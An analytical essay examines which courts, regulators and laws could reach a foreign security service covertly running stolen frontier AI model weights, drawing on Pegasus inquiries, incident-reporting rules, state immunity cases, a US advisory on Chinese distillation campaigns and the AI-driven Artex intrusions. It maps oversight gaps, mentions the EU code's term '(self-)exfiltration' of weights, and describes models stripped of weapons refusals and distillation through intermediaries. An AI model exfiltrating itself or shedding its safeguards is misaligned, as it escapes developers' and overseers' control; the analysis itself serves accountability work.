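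The guide's list of safeguards includes nothing about where a service's software comes from. A complainant could argue that using a stolen model to read messages violates the requirement that surveillance be "in accordance with the law". But the Court mainly uses that requirement to check whether domestic law regulates surveillance clearly enough. Copying the weights probably broke American law, but domestic law may have authorised it. The argument would be stronger in a country that allowed its services to use only approved software.

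A service cannot avoid the Convention by getting its intercepts from an ally. The receiving state must have rules on requesting such material and on storing, examining and deleting it. In Big Brother Watch, the Court found the British rules adequate by 12 votes to 5. These requirements cover only intercepted communications, so they would not apply to a file of stolen model weights that an ally supplied along with the messages.

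### Complaining without proof

People under secret surveillance usually cannot prove it, so the Court relaxes its normal rule that a complainant must show personal harm. Under a test from Roman Zakharov v. Russia, a 2015 case about phone tapping, it first asks whether the surveillance law could apply to the complainant, then whether the country offers an effective remedy. If there is no effective remedy, the complainant does not have to show any particular risk of being watched. Otherwise, they must show that their personal situation puts them at risk.

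The complainants in Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska v. Poland succeeded even though none could point to a specific act of surveillance. They were the chair of the Warsaw Bar and four people who worked for or advised non-governmental organisations. The European Court of Human Rights' *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024) explains that the Court examined the Polish legislation in the abstract and found three violations. Judges approved surveillance without having to confirm a reasonable suspicion against the target. Phone and internet companies had to keep everyone's communications data for a year. Under the anti-terrorism law, the head of the security agency could order surveillance for three months before any independent body was involved.

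In February 2026 the Court applied the test to undercover agents in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (Vassileva, 2026). An environmental association had complained about rules that let the Bulgarian security agency place agents inside private organisations without the organisations' consent. The association did not have to show that it was a likely target. The government suggested that victims could sue the agents, but the Court noted a "level of unreality" in this because victims had no lawful way of finding out about the agents.

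If the country in the in-house case has weak remedies, one of its citizens could challenge its rules on analysing intercepted messages without knowing about the stolen model. This would get around part of the knowledge test. But the Court would be judging legislation, so it might require better rules on automated analysis without considering the model. People abroad may also be able to complain. In *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders*, Privacy International welcomes a ruling that held Britain responsible for surveillance of people in other countries.

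The remedy is also slow. The Court can find a violation and award money, and a committee of governments then supervises the state's response. In Pietrzak the complainants asked for no damages and received only their costs. Vassileva expects the Bulgarian judgment to change little in practice, and notes that Bulgaria has failed for sixteen years to implement an earlier judgment on the rule of law. None of these cases involved anything close to an order to delete a particular file from an intelligence server.

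### When EU data protection law still applies

The main EU data protection laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most organisations, and the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the police. Both exclude national security, but the EU's Court of Justice limits that exclusion to action by the state alone. The AI Act leaves data protection law in place. Vogiatzoglou therefore argues on Verfassungsblog that the data protection rules apply if, for example, an internet provider or a police force first collected the data.

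It is less certain whether EU law still applies once a security service has the data. Suppose a phone company must hand over its customers' messages and the service feeds them to the stolen model. EU law covers what the company does but not what the service does alone, and the service arguably does the analysis alone. On Vogiatzoglou's broader reading, EU law would also cover the analysis because the data came from a private company. If the narrower reading is right, a data protection authority could inspect only the phone company, which knows nothing about the model.

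A security service that taps a cable or hacks a phone without a telecoms company's help is even harder for the law to reach. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou criticise the case law for overlooking spyware such as Pegasus, which can take data straight from a phone.

The contractor case is more promising because a company that hosts the analysis system handles personal data for the service, and under the GDPR a data protection authority can normally enter its premises and ask what software it runs. The government would argue that the company was acting as part of the state. As with the AI Act, that dispute might have to go to the Court of Justice, but here the law's wording does not settle it in the government's favour.

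An inspector who gained access would have some reason to ask where the model came from. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that an organisation deploying someone else's model should check whether the developer had trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. A company holding stolen weights would struggle to show that it had made this check. However, the check protects people whose data was used in training, and a stolen model could still pass it.

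The Law Enforcement Directive clearly applies in the police case. The police must assess the impact of new technology that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and in some cases consult the data protection authority before they start. They must also keep logs and secure the data. The authority would learn that the police were using a language model to read people's messages and could forbid it, but it would have no power over the intelligence service's own copy of the model.

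China's Personal Information Protection Law is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it expressly applies to state organs and has no general exclusion for national security. A security organ may handle personal information only within its legal powers. If it breaks the rules, its superiors or the responsible departments order it to correct the problem. China is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and no independent court or authority enforces these duties, so enforcement again depends on the organ's superiors.

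### Pegasus in Hungary

The closest precedent for covert use of a foreign tool is the Pegasus affair. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO, takes control of a phone and can read its messages, including encrypted ones, and switch on the microphone. In July 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that governments had used it against journalists and politicians. The Hungarian news site Direkt36 identified investigative journalists and media owners among the targets.

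Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, opened an investigation on its own initiative and had extensive formal powers to conduct it. The EDPB (2021) confirmed in a letter to a member of the European Parliament that NAIH could investigate secret surveillance and classified information. NAIH's president, Péterfalvi (2022), explains in *The Protection of Privacy During the Covert Collection of Information* that Hungarian privacy law covers all covert information gathering by the national security services in Hungary. NAIH can enter premises, copy documents, order the deletion of unlawfully processed data and impose fines. It receives only 10 to 20 complaints about covert surveillance a year.

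The Hungarian ombudsman had less access. According to HCLU, a Hungarian civil liberties group, the ombudsman can see some classified data but not the technical details of the services' methods, and has to ask the responsible minister to check those and report back. A rule like this would make it very hard for an ombudsman to detect a stolen model, because which model a service runs is a technical detail of its methods.

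NAIH published its conclusions in early 2022. According to The Budapest Times, the authority confirmed that the services had used Pegasus in several of the cases reported in the press. It examined about 100 permits from the justice ministry and found them all legitimate and justified. Many details are to stay classified until 2050. Global Data Review's *Hungary on the offensive over Pegasus scandal* (2022) adds that the authority threatened criminal action against people involved in uncovering the spyware's use.

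There is good reason to doubt how much the finding on the permits proves. In 2016 the Strasbourg Court held in Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary that Hungary's system for authorising this surveillance violated the Convention. The interior ministry then drafted a bill that would have let NAIH overrule the justice minister when the target was a journalist, a member of parliament or a cleric. But the minister could still authorise surveillance alone when the Pegasus permits were issued, so a permit could comply with Hungarian law and still breach the Convention. Péterfalvi himself warned parliament in 2016 that the services sent the minister more requests than one person could review in depth.

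After Viktor Orbán lost power in an election, the services reviewed their own past conduct. His successor, Péter Magyar, said on 4 December 2026 that an interim report to parliament showed they had watched government critics and the opposition without grounds, according to B.T.'s *Magyar* (2026). ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026) reports 40 cases that may have legal consequences. This account comes from a political opponent and concerns surveillance in general, so it does not show that NAIH was wrong about the Pegasus permits. But it makes it harder to treat a clean report from a well-equipped authority as conclusive.

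### Poland and Spain

In Poland, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought Pegasus in 2017, partly with money from a fund for crime victims. A Senate committee controlled by the opposition investigated from 2022. It could not compel witnesses or demand secret files, and relied largely on experts and victims of the surveillance. In 2023 it concluded that the use of Pegasus was illegal under Polish law. Of the three countries, Poland came closest to a finding about the tool as well as the people it was used against.

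A change of government also led to disclosures in Poland. In April 2024 the new prosecutor general reported that the services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The lower house of parliament set up a committee of inquiry that could summon witnesses, and prosecutors began criminal investigations. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, whose legitimacy the new government disputes, ruled that the committee was unconstitutional, but the committee continued its work.

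Polish courts had authorised much of this surveillance, apparently without being told which tool the services would use. The judges may have thought they were approving an ordinary phone tap. A judge who approves the interception of messages is even less likely to learn which AI model will translate them.

The Canadian research group Citizen Lab reported in April 2022 that spyware had targeted at least 65 people linked to the Catalan independence movement in Spain. The head of the intelligence service, the CNI, told a closed parliamentary committee that it had watched 18 of them with a Supreme Court judge's approval. The national ombudsman examined the judge's orders and found that the CNI had acted lawfully in those 18 cases. The targeting of the other people on Citizen Lab's list remained unexplained. The government dismissed the head of the CNI in May.

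Pegasus also infected the Spanish prime minister's phone, and a judge at the National Court tried to find out who was responsible. He closed the case in July 2023 because Israel had not answered his requests, and reopened it the following year after receiving information from France. If a model were stolen, the foreign country would be the victim and would have good reason to answer a judge's requests, but the judge would first have to know about the theft.

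### How a stolen model differs from Pegasus

Pegasus is an optimistic precedent for two reasons. Governments bought it from a company that had customers, contracts and export licences. It was also found on victims' phones. Spyware is hard to identify without expert forensic analysis (Privacy International, 2026), but someone outside the government can at least examine a phone. A model that reads intercepted messages runs entirely on the service's computers and leaves nothing on the sender's phone, so the evidence that started all three national investigations would not exist.

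A third difference is legal, in that Pegasus is itself the intrusion. In its submission in a group of pending Strasbourg cases against Azerbaijan, Privacy International argues that no use of such spyware can be lawful, necessary or proportionate. It relies on Szabó and Vissy, under which secret surveillance must be strictly necessary both to protect democratic institutions and to obtain vital intelligence in a particular operation. In its view, spyware fails this test because it gives access to the whole phone, regardless of what investigators need.

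If the Court agreed, it would, unusually, be condemning a tool rather than the rules for using it. But the reasoning depends on what the tool does to its target. A translation model works on messages the service already has, and a stolen copy would intrude on the people who wrote them no more than a licensed one.

Elections may also do less to expose covert use of a foreign model. New ministers in Budapest and Warsaw had political reasons to reveal how their predecessors had spied on the opposition. They would have much less reason to reveal that their country's spies had stolen a model from an American company, especially if analysts still found it useful.

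### Secret code in Spain and Serbia

Courts can sometimes make a government disclose software it wants to keep secret. In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court granted Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, the country's electricity benefits system, after two lower courts had sided with the government. The court accepted that publishing code can carry security risks, but found that this did not override the public's right to know how the system reached its decisions.

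The Serbian dispute, unlike Civio's, ended without disclosure of the algorithm. Prabu and Wisniak report that a 2021 law introduced algorithms into decisions on social benefits, and that critics feared discrimination against groups such as the Roma. The equality commissioner asked to see the algorithm after a series of complaints, and the government refused. This refusal is in some ways more worrying than the one Civio received, because the commissioner is a public authority with a legal mandate.

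Both disputes concerned the civilian welfare administration's systems, not those of an intelligence service. The systems made decisions about people who knew they had applied for help. Civio had noticed that BOSCO was turning away people who qualified.

An intelligence service's model would probably be classified from the start, and a person whose messages it had summarised would receive no decision to question. Publishing a stolen model's weights would also be an odd remedy, because anyone could then copy the model, and the public would learn very little from billions of numbers. A court could more sensibly order the service to disclose the model's name and source, perhaps only to a judge with security clearance.

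### When the output reaches a criminal court

In the police case, unlike the in-house case, a defendant has a personal stake. Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees a fair trial, gives defendants a chance to challenge the prosecution's evidence. According to the European Court of Human Rights, judges must consider whether the way the authorities obtained evidence casts doubt on its reliability, and how much other evidence supports the case. If a prosecutor relied on a model's translation of an intercepted call, the defence could ask which model produced the translation and how often that model makes mistakes.

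The Court also accepted, in a 2024 decision on EncroChat, that defendants can complain about data taken from a closed network without first admitting they used the network. French police had infiltrated EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, with methods the French authorities kept secret. Defence lawyers across Europe have spent years trying to find out how the operation worked, with mixed success, and many courts convicted their clients anyway.

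The prosecution can easily avoid relying on the model's translation by having a human translator redo the few messages that matter and presenting only the new version. The police would then have found the suspect through the model, but it would not appear in the evidence. Even if its use came out, a reliable translation by a stolen model could well survive a challenge, because the European Court of Human Rights leaves the admissibility of evidence mainly to national law and looks at the fairness of the trial as a whole.

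### Uses that affect nobody with a right to complain

All these routes depend on a link to a particular person. If analysts use the stolen model to plan a military exercise, look for flaws in a foreign power grid's software or help design a missile, they may process no personal data and read no private messages. The Convention does not allow people to complain in the general interest, and the relaxed rule for secret surveillance helps only those whom a surveillance law could affect. Data protection authorities have no jurisdiction where no personal data is involved. These uses may be far more dangerous than translation, but they are harder to challenge in court.

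Judges and data protection authorities also do not examine whether the model is safe. They may ask whether it is accurate about a person and keeps that person's data secure, but they have no particular reason to ask whether the service has removed the model's refusals to help with weapons, or whether criminals could steal the copy again. Article 2 of the Convention, however, requires states to protect life, and in Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004) the Court held Turkey responsible for a fatal methane explosion at a rubbish tip whose dangers officials knew about. A badly guarded frontier model might someday support a similar argument, but probably only after a disaster had made the connection clear.

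### Legal review of new weapons

Military use is subject to a different rule, which applies even if no one files a complaint. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. All EU countries and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

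The word "acquires" covers acquisition without consent, so a state that stole a weapon would still have to review it. It is harder to say whether an AI model is a weapon or a means or method of warfare. A stolen model that guided a drone to its target would very likely need a review as part of the weapon system. One that ranked possible targets for a commander is more debatable, since a person still decides, but there is a good case for reviewing it if commanders rely on the ranking. A model that translated intercepted messages would almost certainly not need a review, even in wartime, because translation is ordinary intelligence work.

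The reviewers could learn a lot about a model, because judging whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians requires test results and some account of how the model fails. A unit that could not supply documents from the developer would have to explain why. An Article 36 review is therefore one of the few legal procedures in which someone might ask about a stolen model before its first use.

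But each state carries out its own reviews. The treaty creates no inspectorate and does not require governments to publish the results, and only a minority of the parties are known to have a regular procedure. The reviewers are usually officials of the defence ministry or the armed forces, who may answer to the same minister as the people who want the weapon. They also have to judge the weapon's use, not how the state obtained it, so a stolen targeting model could pass if it worked accurately and under proper control.

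## What the developer and its home country can do

The authorities described so far belong to the country whose service runs the stolen model, and few of them have any reason to ask who made it. The developer and its home government have a strong reason to ask, but they cannot inspect a foreign service's servers and may not know that a theft has happened.

### When a developer must report a theft

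California, New York and the EU require the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to an authority. The two American laws apply to "frontier developers", defined as those that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The table gives the part of each rule that deals with stolen weights.

| Rule | When a theft counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
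| California, SB 53 | If it "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | If it "results in death or bodily injury" | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" | 5 days after the developer becomes aware | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

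The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". This includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modification of them, and their "exfiltration" (removal from the developer's systems), but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. In the in-house case, where the model only processes messages, the developer could discover the break-in and work out which country was responsible, yet still not have to report it to California.

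Another provision sets a 24-hour deadline when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not close the gap, because a theft counts as a critical safety incident only after it has hurt someone.

A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", but this does not cover theft by spies who copy a model's weights themselves. The harm must come from an incident in which a frontier model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The term covers more than a billion dollars in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, and a frontier model's weights could easily be worth that much. But the developer could say that it has lost nothing, since it still has the original, and according to an analysis by the California State Assembly,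 a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the injury condition to amendments made shortly before the bill passed. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 listed theft of model weights as a reportable incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm". A theft by a foreign intelligence service would arguably have met that test as soon as the developer discovered it. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead uses California's wording, including the injury condition. The governor signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

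A reporting duty could reasonably leave out failed or minor intrusions. A large company detects unauthorised access all the time, and an emergency office that received a report of each attempt would soon stop reading them. The duty could still cover every case in which a complete copy of frontier weights leaves a developer's systems, because this happens so rarely that the reports would produce very little paperwork.

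The EU code of practice comes much closer to covering the theft of a model for intelligence work. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. In the version of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, exfiltration means access to the model's weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor". A foreign spy is plainly an unauthorised actor. Providers have five days to report once they reasonably suspect such a theft, even if nobody has been hurt.

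The AI Office has the better argument that a developer must report stolen weights even if the theft causes no further harm. The code gives stolen weights their own deadline, which would be pointless if a theft counted only when it also caused one of the harms with separate deadlines. A developer that wanted to keep quiet could argue that such a theft is not a serious incident, because the code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code also binds only the companies that signed it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

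It is also unclear whether the code protects unreleased models. Pistillo treats the Act's application to them as an open question, though the code includes a commitment to track incidents along the "entire model lifecycle". Such a gap would matter if a thief wanted the developer's newest model, which may not have been released yet.

Other laws may require disclosure where these do not. For example, a 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose material cyberattacks to investors. Most developers would probably also call the FBI for help.

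### What happens to a report

All three sets of rules put duties on the developer whose model is stolen. If a developer fails to report an incident, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same law puts no duties on a foreign security service that steals the model. It defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model, and its definition of a person lists individuals, companies and other "nongovernmental" groups. A foreign security service did not train the model and, as part of a government, is not a person under the Act.

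The American reports contain very little. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, but not who was responsible. The state's Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the federal government, and from 2027 it will publish a yearly summary without names. New York's office has similar discretion, and its summaries start in 2028.

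Under the EU code, the developer reports more, including the chain of events and, eventually, an analysis of the root cause. It updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is "resolved", meaning that it has taken measures to put the harm right "if possible" and to deal with the remaining risks. Putting the harm right is not possible when weights have been stolen, so the developer could repair the flaw in its network, send the final report within 60 days and close the case while the security service was still running its copy.

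If an EU country's intelligence service stole the model, such a report would be one of the few ways a European AI authority could learn of the theft. The AI Office would know that a model had been stolen but probably not who had it. The national authorities that received the report might include one from the country whose service stole the model. None of these authorities could use the report to enter the service's premises, because the AI Act's national security exclusion would still cover the service's use of the model.

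### Prosecuting the thieves

American criminal law covers the theft of model weights better than the reporting laws do. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers the break-in. A closed model's weights should qualify as a trade secret because their secrecy makes them valuable and the developer takes reasonable steps to protect them, even if those steps would not stop a state.

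Prosecution works when the suspect is within reach. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and data centres for China's benefit, and he lived in California. An insider who stole a model's weights for a foreign security service could face similar charges.

Prosecutors can charge foreign officers who stay at home, but are unlikely to bring them to trial. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies in the United States, and none of them has stood trial. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source, and the Belgian authorities arrested him and sent him to the United States. A court sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets, but he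 went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Chinese police face the same limits. In April 2025 the police in Harbin put three people they described as NSA agents on a wanted list for alleged cyberattacks, but they have no prospect of arresting them in the United States.

Even a successful trial would deal only with how the officer got the file. An American judge can imprison the officer but cannot make a foreign ministry delete its copy. Bringing charges may also expose an intelligence source, because prosecutors have to show how they know who did it.

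If an ally stole the model, as in the in-house case, the American government might well prefer to complain privately. A private complaint would have a better chance of changing something, because a minister who received it would have to ask the service what it was running. The ally's oversight body might then learn of the model for the first time. But the minister could also deny everything, and American officials have no obligation to tell the oversight body themselves.

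### Suing a foreign state

The developer can also sue for the theft of its trade secrets. In the United States, its main obstacle is the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which protects foreign states from lawsuits unless an exception applies. One exception covers a state's commercial activities, and another covers some wrongful acts that cause injury or loss of property in the United States.

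The exceptions to state immunity for commercial activity and for wrongful acts have not helped victims of state hacking much. Elliott Broidy, an American political fundraiser, sued Qatar, partly under trade secret law, alleging that it had hacked his emails. In 2020 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Qatar was immune. It ruled that espionage of this kind was not commercial activity, and that the exception for wrongful acts does not cover decisions that involve a government's policy discretion. In 2017 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., had ruled against a man in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had infected his home computer with spyware. It held that the exception for wrongful acts applies only if the whole wrong takes place in the United States, and Ethiopia had acted partly from abroad. A foreign security service that copied a model while working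 from its own offices could rely on both decisions. It would be in a weaker position if its government passed the weights to a company that sold services based on them, because that looks much more like commercial activity.

A British developer would have a similar problem. In 2022 an English judge let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. The judge used an exception in Britain's State Immunity Act for personal injury and damage to "tangible property", which does not include a file of weights.

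Contractors are easier to sue than states because immunity protects them less. When WhatsApp sued NSO, the maker of Pegasus, in California, NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2021. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge reduced this to about $4 million but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. A company that hosted a stolen model for a European service could face the same kind of claim if an American court had jurisdiction over it. If the company did not know where the file came from, its liability would depend largely on whether it should have known.

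State immunity does not protect a state in its own courts, so in the in-house case the American developer could sue in the EU country whose service has the model. Every EU country has put the 2016 Trade Secrets Directive into national law. The directive treats unauthorised copying of electronic files as unlawful, along with later use by someone who should have known about the copying. Judges can order the infringer to stop and to destroy the files that contain the secret, a remedy that most AI and intelligence laws lack.

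The government would have a good defence, however. The directive treats acquiring or using a secret as lawful where national law allows it, and the government would point to the statute that lets its service hack foreign targets. The developer could reply that a power to collect intelligence does not include a power to take a company's product for everyday use. I have found no ruling on this. The developer would also have to prove that the service had the weights while the government withheld the evidence as a state secret, so it could hardly use the legal route to deletion without a leak or a defector.

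### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls govern what may leave a country and who may receive it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. Such a rule mainly restrains the developer and its customers. A spy who copies the weights over a network would ignore the licence requirement, although violating it could add another charge to an indictment.

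The United States can also restrict what the thief buys. Companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List generally cannot receive American technology without a licence. A proposal in Just Security, an American forum on law and security policy, would use the list against Chinese companies that distil American models. It would also use financial sanctions under emergency powers and two lists of companies tied to China's military, with the measures escalating in phases. These measures would hurt a company that needs foreign chips, investors and customers, but a security service has no investors and may be able to buy the computing power it needs through others.

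Governments also weigh these measures against what else they want from the other country. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, reports that the White House held back from listing the company to avoid inflaming tensions before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. It held back even though DeepSeek was accused of helping China's military and intelligence services, and restricting such help is a central purpose of the list.

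China is now developing its own export controls, which would matter if an American agency stole a Chinese model. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that exporters must register listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

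An engineer who carried an unreleased model from Hangzhou to an American agency might break these rules, but the agency itself would not be an exporter. China's criminal law punishes people who steal trade secrets for foreign organisations, but China could not enforce that law inside the NSA, just as the United States cannot enforce its laws in Beijing.

### The advisory on distillation

The American government's most detailed public accusation about foreign use of its companies' models concerns distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned in a memo that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the copies can lose their guardrails (described in Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The joint advisory by the NSA,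 CISA and FBI followed in September.

The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and allege that they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. They call this extraction the core of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot AI allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. To get around regional bans, the companies allegedly used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that pass requests on and hide who sent them. MiniMax tried to get Anthropic's coding tool to identify itself as a MiniMax product.

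Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model was available before August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot AI also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for free. Despite these errors, the companies' own logs support the main allegation. Anthropic had separately traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

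The advisory's summary says the campaigns happened "Likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The advisory describes the companies' access as a breach of the developers' terms of use. It does not allege that a Chinese security service ran the resulting models or that anyone copied weights.

Distillation is a harder legal case than theft of a model's weights. American trade secret law allows reverse engineering, and a developer shows a model's answers to every customer. Using false accounts may still count as improper means, but a court would have to decide whether the answers revealed a secret, which is not in doubt when someone copies the weights.

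The advisory penalised nobody. It recommends that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence with each other. Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026), a CNN report, includes early reactions from both governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. The Chinese embassy called the accusation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Trump was due to receive Xi in Washington later that month, so the US government again had a reason to wait.

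The advisory's methods of detection would not find a stolen copy, because they all depend on requests to the developer.

### Artex

The Artex intrusions show who responds when a foreign state is suspected of using AI covertly. A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 as a tool for defending networks, and hackers adapted it for attacks. It is not a stolen model. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that American officials now think hackers tied to China most likely used it to enter several government networks, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI. The FBI's National Crime Information Center database and the Agriculture Department also seem to have been targets. It was unclear how serious the breaches were.

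Artex uses AI agents to automate steps in an attack that once needed a person, and typically tries many exploits for known, unpatched flaws against its targets. It relies entirely on outside AI models, according to an FBI advisory from November. A vendor that hosted one of those models could therefore cut off the hackers' access to it.

The CIA and other spy agencies discovered the breach of an intelligence system, the FBI warned potential victims, and Microsoft reported that state-aligned Chinese groups were using the tool. No AI regulator took part. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency declined to comment, and that the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee wanted the government to rebuild that agency after job cuts.

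This division of work makes sense because security agencies can trace servers, share warnings and disrupt an attack, and an AI regulator can do none of these things abroad. But the agencies act to protect their own country's networks. They do not ask whether the foreign service followed its own law, and they have no reason to want it to use AI more carefully. They also noticed Artex because it attacked them, so they could miss a model that only sorts intercepted messages on a closed network.

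The engineer took the public code down in October, but copies and modified versions still circulate. The same would be true of weights.

### What a supplier can switch off

Licensed use gives the developer much more control, as Microsoft showed in 2025. In August, the Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that an internal review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

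Microsoft did this without a court order and without reading the customer's data. Smith said the review had relied on the company's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. Use of a stolen model generates no such records. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere soon after the first article, which limited the decision's effect. Journalists, rather than Microsoft, discovered the use. An earlier review, in May, had found no evidence of a breach of Microsoft's terms, and the company had warned that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers.

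A developer can do little to stop misuse of a model once the user has downloaded its weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, into a tool called ChatBIT for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised, but it could not cut off the researchers' access because they had their own copy of the weights.

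Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because the researchers who built it on Llama published a paper. A security service with a stolen model has strong reason not to publish. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy, but it can withhold corrections, support and the next version, so the copy falls further behind with each new release. To keep up, the service would have to steal again, and each attempt would give the developer another chance to catch it.
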